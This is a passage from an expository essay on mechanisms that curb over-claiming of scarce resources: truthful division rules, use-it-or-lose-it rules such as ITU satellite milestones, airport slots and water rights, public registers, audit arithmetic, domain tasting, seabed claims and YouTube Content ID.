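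Suppose the only amounts available are 20 and 50, and α is 0.5. A claimant that needs 30 is indifferent between them, because 20 units are worth 20 to it and 50 are worth 30 minus 10 for the surplus. A claimant that needs 35 gets 50, which is 15 more than it can use. One that needs 25 could also get 50 by exaggerating, but the surplus would make 50 worth less to it than 20.

In general, if v and u are neighbouring available amounts, with v the smaller, the dividing line is

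(v + αu) / (1 + α)

Raising α from 0.5 to 10 moves the cutoff between 20 and 50 from 30 to 47.3. Most claimants between 20 and 50 then accept 20, which leaves more for those the planner hasn't visited yet.

A simpler truthful rule gives everyone what they ask for, up to a cap. Salamat and colleagues study a planner who visits two claimants and wants to meet a fair share of each one's need. They prove that a cap is best if surplus does little enough harm. If surplus does a lot of harm, a rule that leaves a gap between the available amounts can work better. In one numerical example with α = 10, a rule with a gap scored about 0.37 on their measure of fairness, and the best cap scored about 0.35.

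In 1,440 simulated scenarios with three claimants and a planner who assumed that everyone was honest, the loss was greatest at intermediate levels of scarcity, averaging 36.4% when the stock was 40% of expected need. When there is very little to share, the planner limits large awards anyway, and when there is plenty, claimants have little reason to exaggerate. The best truthful rule recovered part of the loss.

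All of this depends on surplus harming whoever holds it. For A and B, the planner would first need a charge on each unit, like the one that made the uniform rule reveal need. The model also assumes that every claimant lies whenever they would benefit from lying. Salamat and colleagues leave to future work the case where some claimants are honest anyway.

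## Use-it-or-lose-it rules

A use-it-or-lose-it rule allows a claim at first and later removes whatever the claimant has left unused. A queue or a penalty for lying has to discourage a false claim before the claimant makes it.

John Locke described a limit of this kind in the fifth chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that people come to own what nature provides by working on it, such as by gathering fruit, but may take only as much as they can use before it spoils. Anything beyond that belongs to others. He applied the same limit to land. If a man let the grass in his enclosure rot on the ground, anyone else could take the land, even though it was fenced.

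Locke objected to waste, but not to large holdings as such. He thought that someone who trades plums that would rot in a week for nuts that last a year wrongs nobody, and neither does someone who trades the nuts for metal or diamonds and accumulates as many as he likes. His limit on spoilage therefore doesn't restrict holdings of durable things, such as the internet names that squatters held on Namecoin. Water and radio frequencies are harder to classify. Whatever the holder leaves unused today is lost, but the supply renews tomorrow, so the holder never sees anything rot. Modern use-it-or-lose-it rules replace the spoilage test with a deadline for use.

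### When pretending pays

Under a use-it-or-lose-it rule, an owner loses a holding if they have not used it in a stated way by a stated time. Somebody has to decide what counts as use, how much of the holding the owner must use and by when, who checks, and what the owner forfeits.

In the running example, A and B each get 50 units if both claim 100. B needs only 30. Suppose that B values the other 20 at 0.2 each as a reserve, and that holding a reserve does not count as use. If B gives up those units and 10 of them go to A, total value rises from 84 to 90.

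B loses 4 by this, so it may prefer to pretend to use the surplus. It could run water onto bare ground, or keep a computer busy with pointless sums. B gains by pretending whenever the cost is below 0.2 per surplus unit. At a cost of 0.1, B spends 2 to keep its 20 units and total value falls to 82, which is worse than having no rule. At 0.19 the total is 80.2. Just above 0.2, B stops pretending and the total rises to 90. If B could sell 10 of the units to A for 0.6 each, as in the earlier bargain, it would pretend to use those 10 at any cost below 0.6 per unit.

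The other choices move this break-even point. If owners have to use only 80% of what they hold, B's honest use of 30 units lets it keep 37.5. Each further unit then requires 0.8 units of sham use, so pretending is worthwhile up to a cost of 0.25. With a threshold of 10%, the same honest use would let B keep 300 units.

Suppose instead that the values are yearly and owners have to show use only once every five years. A surplus unit is worth 1 to B over those five years, so B will spend up to 1 on pretending to use it for a single year.

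Better checking makes sham use less attractive. If an inspector detects half of all sham use and takes back the units involved, pretending pays only when it costs less than 0.1. If B would lose its entire holding, a 12% chance of detection would be enough to deter it even if pretending cost nothing. But the same penalty could ruin an honest owner who had one bad year.

### Paper satellites

Satellites need radio frequencies, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the international register of who may use which. Governments file plans for networks with the ITU on behalf of operators. In many frequency bands, a later filer has to coordinate with an earlier one, even if the earlier network does not exist yet. People in the industry call a satellite that exists only in a filing a "paper satellite".

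Falle, Wright and colleagues, in *One million (paper) satellites* (2023), counted the satellites in filings made between 2017 and 2022 for constellations of ten or more. After trying to exclude repeated filings for the same satellites, they found more than a million, over 115 times the number then operating. Eight of the constellations had more than 10,000 satellites each. ITU staff informally put the total at 1.8 million by November 2025, according to *SNIFFLES I* (2026), a study of satellite interference with radio astronomy.

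In September 2021 Rwanda filed for 337,320 satellites, the largest filing in the 2023 count. Media reports linked it to a French company, E-Space. France filed a separate network of 116,640 satellites for E-Space in June 2023, which left the company's real plans unclear. None of the Rwandan satellites had reached orbit by January 2026, as Hill notes in *Weekly Wrap* (2026), but the network was not late under the ITU's rules.

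An operator has seven years from the date of its filing to start using the frequencies, and a single satellite is enough. In 2019 the ITU's member states added milestones for constellations in certain frequency bands and services. According to ITU's *Non-geostationary satellite systems*, operators must deploy 10% of a constellation within two years, 50% within five and all of it within seven. These periods start at the end of the original seven years, so the milestones fall 9, 12 and 14 years after the filing. News reports often leave out this starting point.

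The table applies these dates to two cases. STEAM-2B is a filing that Norway made for SpaceX's Starlink satellites. CTC-1 and CTC-2 are the two largest networks that China filed in late December 2025, with 96,714 satellites each.

| | STEAM-2B | CTC-1 and CTC-2 together |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites filed | 1,584 | 193,428 |
| Seven-year period ends | 1 January 2024 | late December 2032 |
| 10% due | 158 by 1 January 2026 | about 19,300 by late December 2034 |
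| 50% due | 792 by 1 January 2029 | 96,714 by late December 2037 |
| 100% due | 1,584 by 1 January 2031 | 193,428 by late December 2039 |

STEAM-2B passed its first milestone with one satellite to spare. ITU's *STEAM-2B* (2026) lists 159 deployed satellites, from 62 launches, in 21 of the filing's 72 orbital planes. SpaceX had thousands of satellites in orbit by then, so it seems to have assigned this filing about as many as the rule required. These are real, working satellites, but a tenth of the constellation was enough to keep the claim to the rest until 2029.

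The penalty for missing a milestone is also mild. Under Resolution 35, which contains the rule, an operator that misses the first milestone may keep a constellation of up to ten times the number of satellites it has deployed. The limit falls to twice the number deployed if it misses the second milestone, and to the number deployed if it misses the third.

Suppose an operator wants 2,000 satellites but files for 96,714. If it has 400 in orbit at the first milestone, its filing shrinks to 4,000. If it has 1,000 at the second, the filing shrinks to 2,000, the number it wanted. It can still launch every satellite it meant to, but later filers have had to plan around the larger number for nine years.

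Falle and colleagues doubt that the milestones deter speculation, because governments filed for more than 900,000 satellites after adopting them. Some of those filings must reflect real plans, since launching became much cheaper. But it is hard to see why the milestones would have deterred speculators, because even a filing made in early 2020 does not face its first one until 2029.

### What China filed, and why

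The Chinese filings cover about 203,000 satellites in 14 constellations. According to Hill, the research institute behind CTC-1 and CTC-2 applied for them one day before it was registered as an organisation.

Chinese media describe the filings as lawful and routine. China Daily's *Multiple satellite filings demonstrate transparency, responsibility and ambition* (2026) points out that low orbits are filling up, that the ITU's system favours whoever comes first, and that operators must file two to seven years before launch. It calls the filings "commitment rather than speculation" and mentions factories that can build 1,000 satellites a year. Other Chinese commentary is more modest. An expert cited in *China outlines mega constellations in ITU satellite filings* (Seibo, 2026) accepts that some of the satellites will never reach orbit but says the filings leave room for growth.

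Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, argues that the filing is too large to be a near-term deployment plan. China in Space's *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful* estimates that building the two CTC networks would take at least a century, even with all of China's existing and planned satellite factories. It also reports that Chinese writers suggest the filing is meant to start a debate about how the ITU allocates frequencies, now that Starlink dominates low orbit.

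The first milestone is more realistic than the full plan. It requires launching about 2,150 satellites a year for nine years, slightly fewer than the 2,300 SpaceX launched in 2025. Completing both networks on time would require launching about 13,800 a year, six times SpaceX's 2025 rate. China had launched only 116 and 108 satellites for its two leading constellations by October 2025, according to Advanced Television's *China wants 200,000 satellites* (2026).

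The two explanations are compatible. China may well intend to launch thousands of satellites and have filed for many more because filing for extra ones costs so little. A filing that leaves room for growth is partly a reserve, which the milestones were supposed to prevent.

A larger figure began to circulate in June 2026, when Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026) presented it as a filing. Its source, Saleem's *Even Though SpaceX Dominates The LEO With 10,653 Active Satellites*, gives 244,000 as an estimate of all China's reservations, so there is no sign of a new filing. The number may come from adding the two CTC networks to the 51,300 Chinese satellites that operators had filed for by August 2024 (CGTN, 2026), which gives a total of 244,728.

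Others besides China have made large claims. SpaceX filed for 29,998 satellites through Tonga in 2023. In the 1980s and 1990s, a company acting for Tonga filed for positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on Earth, and leased them to foreign operators.

### Strict deadlines and slow reform

The ITU does enforce its deadlines. Australia asked for two more years to launch Optus 11, a communications satellite that had to be in position by January 2028, because the manufacturer was running about four years late. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board refused in July 2026. Forrester (2026) reports in *ITU denies Australia’s request for satellite launch delay* that the board held the operator had knowingly taken a risk by choosing a new and complex design.

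The Board was more lenient with Canada's MULTUS constellation. It had already extended the deadline to 6 January 2026, and it granted five more days when the launch of ten satellites slipped from 5 to 11 January, according to ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026). Two of those satellites were enough to meet the 10% milestone. An operator may therefore lose its rights for being late with one real satellite, even though an operator that files for 300,000 has years before it must launch any.

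Over-filing also slows everyone else down. According to the same minutes, requests to coordinate with other networks take 14 months to process, against a required four. The ITU's governing council has since agreed to add staff for two years, and its November 2026 conference in Doha provided more money and better software, according to HeadTopics' *Satelliten-Boom*. These measures should shorten the queue, but they don't give anyone a reason to file for less.

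Falle and colleagues suggest capping the size of constellations, charging higher fees for large filings, or requiring a bond that operators get back once they have removed their satellites from orbit. Hill also raises the idea of market-based fees. Wright and Falle, in *One million paper satellites*, expect that such changes would have to wait for the ITU's 2027 or 2031 conference. Member states have previously rejected fees meant to discourage over-filing, although a charge to recover the ITU's costs eventually curbed some speculative filings for geostationary orbit.

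### Flying to keep a slot

At crowded airports, an airline needs a slot, which is permission to land or take off at a particular time. It normally keeps a series of slots for the next season if it has used at least 80% of them in this one. Any flight it operates counts as use, however few people are on board.

In the winter of 2006–07, British Mediterranean Airways dropped a route to Tashkent and flew an empty airliner between Heathrow and Cardiff six times a week to keep its Heathrow slot. Slots can be worth far more than it costs to keep them this way. Oman Air reportedly paid 75 million dollars for one pair of Heathrow slots in 2016. An airline with a daily pair has to operate 292 return flights a year to reach 80% use. If each return flight were nearly empty and lost 20,000 dollars, keeping the pair would cost under 6 million dollars a year.

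The problem grew when the pandemic cut passenger numbers. The European Union suspended the rule in 2020, then restored it at a lower threshold. In December 2021 Lufthansa's chief executive, Carsten Spohr, said the group would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots, even with the threshold at 50%. These flights were poorly booked but not empty. The European Commission replied that airlines could ask for exemptions, and Ryanair told Lufthansa to sell the seats cheaply.

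Some reports of "ghost flights" overstate the rule's effect. The British government told Parliament that 14,472 international flights departed between March 2020 and September 2021 with at most a tenth of their seats filled. Slot rules were largely suspended then, so most of these flights must have been flown for other reasons, such as carrying cargo or bringing people home.

In ordinary years the rule keeps runways busy, and an airline that no longer wants a route can usually find a better use for the slot than flying an empty aircraft. But the rule frees few of the most valuable slots, because airlines have the most to gain from pretending to need those.

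### Water that a farmer dare not save

In much of the western United States, people acquire a right to water by taking it from a river and putting it to "beneficial use", and older rights take priority in a drought. In California, a holder who doesn't use water for five years can forfeit it. In Colorado, a holder who doesn't use the water for ten years is presumed to have abandoned the right.

Suppose a farmer has a right to 100 acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot covers an acre of land one foot deep) and could grow the same crop with 70 by installing better sprinklers. Under a strict rule, the farmer would pay for the sprinklers and then lose the right to the 30 acre-feet they saved. Continuing to flood the field is safer, and the farmer doesn't have to fake anything, since the water really does go to the crop.

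California's water board found large-scale waste in the Imperial Irrigation District, which supplies farms in the state's southern desert, and ruled in 1984 that the district's water use was unreasonable. In 1988 it ordered the district to save 100,000 acre-feet a year. The agency that supplies Los Angeles and San Diego then agreed to pay for conservation improvements in return for the saved water. California law treats conserved water as if the holder of the water right had used it, so saving water no longer endangers the right.

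The fear of losing water may be stronger than the law justifies. A 2016 report by the Colorado Water Institute says that Colorado courts measure a right mainly by how much water the crops have consumed, so taking extra water that runs back to the river does not enlarge the right. But a farmer who is unsure how a court would rule may take the extra water anyway, which leaves less in the river between where it is taken and where it returns. The rule has probably led to more wasteful use than outright pretence. California's large savings came from an order and a payment.

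### Trademarks and proof of use

Trademark law reserves a name for particular goods, and a company has good reason to list more goods than it sells. In the United States, three years without use count as evidence that the owner has abandoned the mark. Owners must also periodically declare that they still use the mark on everything listed.

Some companies used to satisfy the law with token sales. Procter & Gamble kept a stock of spare brand names by shipping about fifty units of each a year. A federal court held in 1979 that this was not real commercial use, and Congress later changed the definition of use to exclude use made "merely to reserve a right in a mark".

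Declarations alone proved unreliable. In a pilot that began in 2012, the US Patent and Trademark Office picked 500 registrations whose owners had declared continued use and asked for proof of use on some additional goods or services. In 51% of cases, the owner could not verify the use it had claimed. Owners deleted goods or services from 35% of the registrations, and the office cancelled another 16%. It made the audits permanent in 2017.

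Evidence of use can also be false. In *Fake Trademark Specimens*, Beebe and Fromer (2020) studied applications from China that claimed existing use on clothing alone. They estimated that about two-thirds of those filed in 2017 included a fraudulent picture of the product. Faking use is easier for a trademark applicant, who can add a brand name to a photograph in minutes, than for an airline, which has to fly its aircraft. The audits did free unused claims, but they worked best when the owner had been careless or optimistic and had not prepared forged evidence.

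### Leaving things alone

The most serious objection to use requirements as a general limit on boundaries is that they all treat an idle holding as wasted, when many of the things people put inside their boundaries are valuable because nobody uses them. A person may want a room that no one enters, distance from strangers, or a thought that stays unspoken. A nuclear plant needs empty land around it.

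In 2016, the writer Terry Tempest Williams bought federal oil and gas leases on 1,120 acres in Utah and announced that she meant to leave the fuel in the ground. The government cancelled the leases under a use-it-or-lose-it rule that required holders to work towards production, although it would have accepted a company that drilled at a loss.

Use-it-or-lose-it rules affect reserves in the same way. Suppose A needs 20 units beyond its usual 60, but only in one year out of five. Each extra unit is worth 1 in that year and nothing in the others, or 0.2 a year on average. An inspector who visits in any of the other four years will find it idle. If nobody else needs the units, taking them away destroys that value and gains nothing.

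If somebody else does need them, A could lend them out and take them back in the bad year. Each unit would then be worth 1 every year, more than if either party kept it idle. A rule that counts the borrower's use as the owner's would encourage lending. This works for water and computing time but not for privacy, because a diary is no longer private once someone else has borrowed it.

Another reply is to count upkeep or defence as use. The owner of an empty room would keep it by locking the door, and the owner of a buffer zone by mending the fence. This protects valuable holdings that look unused, but it also protects over-claims. If upkeep costs 0.05 a unit, B keeps its 20 surplus units for a total of 1, and total value falls to 83. Namecoin's squatters kept their names by renewing them for a tiny fee. American mining law once required 100 dollars' worth of work a year on each claim, and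 Congress has since replaced most of that requirement with a fee. Counting defence as use also favours the strong, as a standard based on control does.

Since 1973, Colorado has recognised leaving water in a stream as a beneficial use, and rights to do so now cover more than 9,000 miles of streams. Only a state board may hold these rights, and only for the minimum flow that reasonably preserves the natural environment. These restrictions prevent a speculator from claiming a whole river on aesthetic grounds.

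The same approach could protect a margin around a person or a power plant, but someone other than the owner would have to set its width. For private information, even checking whether it is used would cross the boundary. A use requirement suits frequencies and runways, where outsiders can observe use and an idle holder keeps others out. It is a poor way to decide how much of a person's body, mind or private life belongs to them, because wanting to use these things doesn't give anyone else a claim to them.

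## Registers, public challenge and audits

A use requirement removes a claim only after the claimant has held it for some time. A register lets other people examine the claim earlier. It is a public list of claims with rules for adding, disputing and correcting entries. A full procedure has seven steps:

1. The claimant files the claim in a fixed form, such as a map with coordinates or a number of units.
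2. The keeper of the register publishes it.
3. The filing date gives the claim a place in line. Under some rules an earlier claim defeats a later one, while under others it only gets an earlier hearing.
4. For a set period, anyone who would lose by the claim may object.
5. The claimant supplies evidence, and so does anyone who has objected.
6. An official, a panel or a court accepts the claim, reduces it or rejects it.
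7. The keeper corrects the entry, and may have to correct it again if the evidence turns out to be false.

Many registers leave out some of these steps. Namecoin had only the first three, and squatters held about three-quarters of its names.

### What publication does without enforcement

Without a register, A could tell B that it claims 60 units and tell the administrator that it claims 75. A public entry commits A to one figure. If A enters 75 and B enters 30, anyone can add the figures and see that the total exceeds the stock by 5. A can file for more later, but anyone can see the increase by comparing the entries, and the extra units will carry the later date.

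These effects occur without an inspector or court. But the register doesn't show which of the two agents should give up the 5 units. If A enters 70 and B enters 30, nothing overlaps, so nobody has a reason to examine A's 10 surplus units. To remove them, somebody must compare the entry with evidence of A's need and have the power to change the entry and make A comply.

Publishing a claim can also do harm. Others can challenge it only if the description is precise, and a precise description of someone's private records may reveal much of what they wanted to keep private.

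### How priority starts a rush

If the earlier claim takes priority over the later one, the filing date matters more than need. If B files first for all 100 units, A gets nothing and total value is 44. If A files first for all 100, total value is 68. The proportional rule, or any other rule that treats equal claims equally, would produce 84 from the same two claims.

Priority also makes agents file before they know what they need. Suppose B will need either 10 units or 50, with equal probability, and will learn which in a year. If it waits, A may claim everything first. So B files for 50 now, and half the time it ends up with 40 units too many. Governments that file for huge satellite constellations years before launch face a similar incentive.

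The register's keeper can weaken the rush to file early in two ways, though neither prevents over-claiming. The keeper can treat all claims that arrive within a set period as simultaneous and apply a division rule to them, or use each claim's date only to schedule its hearing.

### The arithmetic of audits

An administrator can check some claims and punish the false ones. If a caught claimant keeps what it gained but pays a fine, over-claiming stops paying when

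chance of detection × fine > gain

Usually the administrator also takes back the gain. The claimant then loses both the gain and the fine when caught, so the chance of detection has to be at least

gain / (gain + fine)

Suppose A honestly claims 60 units, and B, which needs 30, claims 100. Under equal awards B gets 50 units, and the 20 it doesn't need are worth 4 to it. If an inspection always reveals the truth and the fine is 16, the administrator has to inspect B's claim with a probability of at least 4/(4 + 16), or 20%, to deter this. Other division rules give B more, so they require more inspections.

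| Rule | B's gain from claiming 100 | Inspections needed with a fine of 16 | With the fine capped at 2 | With no fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 4 | 20% | 67% | 100% |
| Proportional | 6.5 | 29% | 76% | 100% |
| Contested garment | 8 | 33% | 80% | 100% |

The last column matters most for real schemes. If the administrator does nothing more than correct a false claim, B risks nothing by making one, and so has an incentive to over-claim unless detection is certain.

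Inspecting each agent 20% of the time means 0.4 inspections on average. Honest claims raise total value from 84 to 90, so the inspections are worthwhile if each one uses up less than 15 of that value. But the administrator doesn't know in advance that B needs 30. An agent that needed nothing would gain 10 from 50 surplus units, and deterring it with the same fine would require inspecting 38% of the time.

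Legal systems have good reason to cap penalties, even though they then have to inspect more often. A fine of 396 would deter B if inspectors checked only 1% of claims, but B may not have 396 to lose, and inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly condemned one in 20 of the honest claimants they inspected, one in 2,000 honest claimants would lose 396 without having done anything wrong.

### The rule that needs the fewest audits

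The advantage of equal awards in the table is one case of a more general result. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (Ertemel, 2026) studies claims with a part that everyone accepts and a further part that only the claimant knows to be true or false. The model resembles the trusts that compensate asbestos victims, which pay scheduled amounts on standard medical evidence and review other claims individually.

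In the model, every claimant has the same certified amount and may be owed one further fixed amount. The estate covers all the certified amounts but not all the possible extras. An audit reveals the truth, and anyone caught lying has their claim reduced to the certified amount and pays a fine. Ertemel compares all rules that treat equal claims equally, never pay more than a claim and hand out as much of the estate as the claims allow. Of these, only equal awards needs the fewest audits to make honesty a best choice whatever mix of claims comes in.

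Suppose three people each have a certified claim of 10 on an estate of 40, and each might be owed another 20. One who is owed only 10 claims 30, while the others claim 10. Equal awards would pay the others in full and give the liar 20, a gain of 10. The proportional rule would cut the others to 8 each and give the liar 24, a gain of 14. If a liar who is caught loses the gain and pays a fine of 10, the chance of an audit must be at least 50% under equal awards and 58% under the proportional rule to deter the lie. The gain is smaller under equal awards because that rule never reduces anyone's certified amount to pay a larger claim.

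How the agency picks whom to audit also matters. If two of the three claim 30, equal awards gives each of them 15, and the chance of an audit needed to deter lying falls to a third. Suppose both are lying and the agency draws lots for each one separately. Sometimes it catches only one, and the other's award rises to 20. Lying therefore brings 11.1 on average, more than the 10 from honesty. Ertemel's solution is a single draw, in which the agency audits both liars with a chance of one-third and otherwise audits neither, so that lying brings exactly 10 on average.

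A fine of 30 would cut the audits needed in the first case from 50% to 25%. If the law limited the fine to the liar's corrected award, which is 10, the figure would return to 50%. The equal awards rule would still need the fewest audits under that limit.

This is consistent with Zumer and colleagues' finding that the equal awards rule keeps everyone honest only if true claims cost nothing to prove, because in Ertemel's model the agency pays for the audits and honest claimants lose nothing by them. If a court makes claimants pay for their own proof, the rule is not guaranteed to keep them honest.

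The result applies only when claims come in two sizes and audits never err. It also assumes that part of each claim is already beyond dispute, but agents who declare their own boundaries may have no certified part to start from.

### Audits without fines

Some administrators can't impose fines. A food bank, or a non-profit that shares out computing time, doesn't want to take money from the people it serves. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) asked how such a planner could keep claims honest over many rounds.

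In each round the planner gives one item, such as a day on a machine, to one of K agents. Each agent privately learns what the item is worth to it that round, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a number. The highest report normally wins. The planner can then pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true value, but can't take the item back. Its only punishment is to ignore a liar in all later rounds.

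The simplest scheme audits every winner with the same probability, p. A lie gains an agent at most 1 but, if audited, loses it everything it expects to win in future, so an agent whose future is worth more than 1/p stays honest. If p is 10%, that threshold is 10. With two agents, the total value lost through misallocation is then at most 20, however long the scheme runs. But the scheme needs 1,000 audits over 10,000 rounds and 100,000 over a million.

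This wastes audits early on, when agents have a long future to lose, and does too little near the end, when they have almost none. Dai and colleagues' main scheme, AdaAudit, instead sets the chance of an audit at

4(1 + K²) / (rounds left × q × c)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than that. Here q is the estimated share of rounds that the agent wins, and c is a minimum value below which the planner doesn't give out the item. Suppose there are two agents who each win half the time, and c is 0.5. The chance is then 1% with 8,000 rounds left and 10% with 800, and the planner audits every winner in the last 80. Once the estimates are in place, this comes to about 470 audits over 10,000 rounds and 830 over a million. Dai and colleagues prove that the scheme has an equilibrium in which the total loss is at most K², or 4 for two agents.

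The estimate of q depends on the agents' own reports, which they could distort, so the planner shows each new estimate to all the agents and asks whether it is biased. If anyone objects, the planner keeps estimating and audits every win by that agent until the estimate is settled. Dai and colleagues prove that agents have an interest in flagging biased estimates, so this form of public challenge works without a judge.

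The planner must know the number of agents, the number of rounds and c, and must commit to the rule in advance. At least one agent must always value the item at c or more, but the planner needn't know which one. Earlier schemes without money required the planner to know how the agents' values vary, and this one doesn't. It does assume that the agents know this about one another.

Permanent exclusion is a reasonable penalty for lying about machine time, provided that the liar can't come back under another name. It would be a terrible penalty for lying about drinking water, so a planner who can't fine liars may also be unwilling to exclude them from the things people most need.

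### Domain names on approval

On the ordinary internet, companies called registrars sell domain names, and a separate operator keeps the register for each ending, such as .com. A registrar that cancelled a new name within five days used to get a full refund from the operator. Farrell, Lentz and Jones (2007), in *GNSO Issues Report on Domain Tasting*, explain that the refund was meant for typing errors. But speculators used it to register names in bulk, put advertisements on them, and keep only those that drew enough visitors to cover the yearly fee of about 6 dollars, a practice that became known as domain tasting.

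In January 2007, registrars cancelled 47.8 million .com and .net names within the five-day refund period, and ten registrars accounted for 95% of the cancellations. In .org, five registrars cancelled 1.77 million names and kept 10,862. People looking for a name saw it disappear and reappear. Trademark owners could rarely act within five days.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, left the refund in place for small numbers. Each registrar could still cancel up to 10% of its net new registrations in a month, or 50 names if that was more. From July 2008, it had to pay 0.20 dollars for each cancellation above that limit. A new policy, which most operators introduced in April 2009, raised the charge to at least 6.75 dollars. ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting* gives the totals:

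| Month | Charge per excess cancellation | Names cancelled in the refund period |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | none | 17,668,750 |
| July 2008 | $0.20 | 2,785,605 |
| April 2009 | $6.75 or more | 58,218 |

The first charge alone removed 84% of the cancellations, so tasting a typical name must have been worth less than 20 cents. *ICANN Announcement on Domain Tasting* (Greenberg, 2009) reports that people kept about 2.1 million new .com names in June 2008 and almost the same number in April 2009. The charge ended the tasting, with only 432 cancellations above the limit in April 2009, and did not visibly discourage ordinary customers.

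The remedy worked so well because nobody had to judge whether a registration was sincere. The operators already recorded every cancellation, so detection was certain and a small charge was enough. The remedy didn't affect speculators who were willing to pay for a name and hold it.

### Claims on the seabed

Need and entitlement are usually harder to observe than a cancellation. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has rights to the seabed out to 200 nautical miles. It can claim more if it shows that the seabed is a natural extension of its land. A successful claim gives the state control of oil, gas and minerals there, but not of fishing.

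A coastal state sends the evidence for its claim to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, whose 21 members are experts in geology, geophysics or hydrography. The UN publishes a summary of each claim with charts and coordinates, according to the United Nations' *Commission on Limits of Continental Shelf to Hold Sixty-Sixth Session at Headquarters*. The Commission examines the data in private and makes recommendations. Limits that the state sets on the basis of those recommendations are final and binding. If the state disagrees with the recommendations, it can file again.

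The Commission can't fine a state for claiming too much, so it has to examine every claim in detail, which takes a very long time. Mauritius filed a claim around the island of Rodrigues in May 2009. According to Mauritius Times' *Turning Maritime Rights into Sustainable Value* (2026), examination began in 2014, and the Commission approved about 147,000 square kilometres on 30 July 2026. allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026) notes that Mauritius submitted the final version of its file only in 2024, so the Commission may not have caused all of the delay.

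Filing before its neighbour doesn't give a state a better right to the seabed, but there was still a rush to file because many states faced a deadline of 13 May 2009. Of the 98 original claims in the United Nations' *Submissions to the CLCS*, states filed 25 in the 15 days up to 12 May. The table shows recommendations on only 35 of the 98 and doesn't yet include the one for Mauritius. A deadline can evidently cause a rush just as a first-come, first-served rule can, though here a late place in the queue delays a state's rights without giving them to another state.

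Objections are the scheme's weak point, because the Commission doesn't settle disputes between neighbours and its rules bar it from considering a claim to a disputed area unless all the parties agree. The Philippines presented a claim in the South China Sea in July 2026 after 15 years of preparation, according to Sputnik's *菲律宾再次向联合国提交扩展南海大陆架主张* (2026). China, Viet Nam and Malaysia have all opposed it, so the Commission may never look at the evidence. Malaysia and Viet Nam filed a joint claim nearby in 2009, and that claim still has no panel to examine it.

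Surveying the seabed is expensive, but a government can object to a claim by letter, without showing that its own claim is any better. A rule that keeps geologists out of territorial disputes is sensible, but it also lets a state with a very wide claim block a neighbour's modest one.

### Copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube handles too many claims for people to examine each one. Its Content ID system compares uploaded videos with recordings that approved rightsholders supplied. When it finds a match, it makes a claim for the rightsholder, who can block the video or take its advertising income. Rightsholders chose the income in over 90% of cases in 2025.

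TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports what happened to that year's claims:

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |
| Claims that only a court could still settle | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | fewer than 1% of those 10,698 |

The uploaders' success rate doesn't show that two-thirds of disputed claims were false. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that an uploader also wins if the claimant fails to respond within 30 days, and some claimants may not bother. The low rate of disputes is just as hard to interpret, because most claims are probably correct but some uploaders give in to false ones. Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes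 a report saying that creators who depend on YouTube let it take their advertising income because they don't want to put their accounts at risk.

Even an honest claimant can end up with someone else's property. Velasco reports in *YouTube's Copyright System Is So Bad* that in 2026 YouTube blocked a trailer on the channel of NVIDIA, the chip company that had made it. The block was in the name of an Italian television station that had shown the same footage in a news item. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID, YouTube's system for matching recordings, by uploading several thousand videos, and they consider the technology advanced. But even a perfect match doesn't establish who owns the recording.

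A claimant that gives up a false claim when someone disputes it usually loses little more than the income from that claim. If a false claim would earn 10 dollars and a fifth of uploaders successfully dispute such claims, the claimant would make an average of 8 dollars per false claim. A fine of 40 dollars for each successfully disputed claim would reduce that average to zero. Without a fine, false claims would stop being profitable only if every uploader successfully disputed them.

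YouTube's main penalty is to withdraw a rightsholder's access to Content ID. It says it reviews access regularly, and the number of rightsholders with access fell slightly in 2025, to 7,626. It gave no specific reason for the fall, and the published figures don't show how many lost access for making false claims, so outsiders can't tell how large that risk is. But fewer than 107 lawsuits came from 2.5 billion claims, so a false claimant has little to fear from the process itself.

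The threat of losing access to Content ID may still restrain record companies and film studios, which earn a great deal from it. Other people can use a public web form to ask YouTube to remove a video. In 2025 YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of these requests to be likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other tools. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* gives similar figures for late 2023. The difference may be because people who use the form have less to lose, but it may also be because YouTube vets rightsholders before it lets them use Content ID.

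### Who objects

A scheme that relies on objections works only if someone has enough at stake to object. Suppose objecting takes effort worth 5 units, and B has taken 20 units too many. If A needed all of them, A loses 20 and will object. If B took them equally from 100 people, each loses only 0.2 and none will object, although the total harm is the same.

Domain tasting could stop someone from registering a name for a few days, but that person was unlikely to start a legal case over it. ICANN's At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents individual internet users and could object for all of them, requested action in May 2007. Even then, the full charge took almost two years to arrive.

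The seabed beyond every state's shelf is an extreme case because the Convention treats it as the common heritage of mankind, so each square kilometre a state adds to its shelf is a tiny loss to everybody. *Unilateral actions of delineating 'extended continental shelf', advancing deep-sea mining* (Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese government institute's complaint that a major power outside the Convention, evidently the United States, has drawn its own outer limits without going through the Commission. China is a rival with shelf claims of its own, so its motives are probably mixed, but a rival may be the only party with enough interest to defend a common resource. When states do use the Commission, the Commission's experts check the geology whether or not anyone objects, which protects the common seabed better than a right to complain would.

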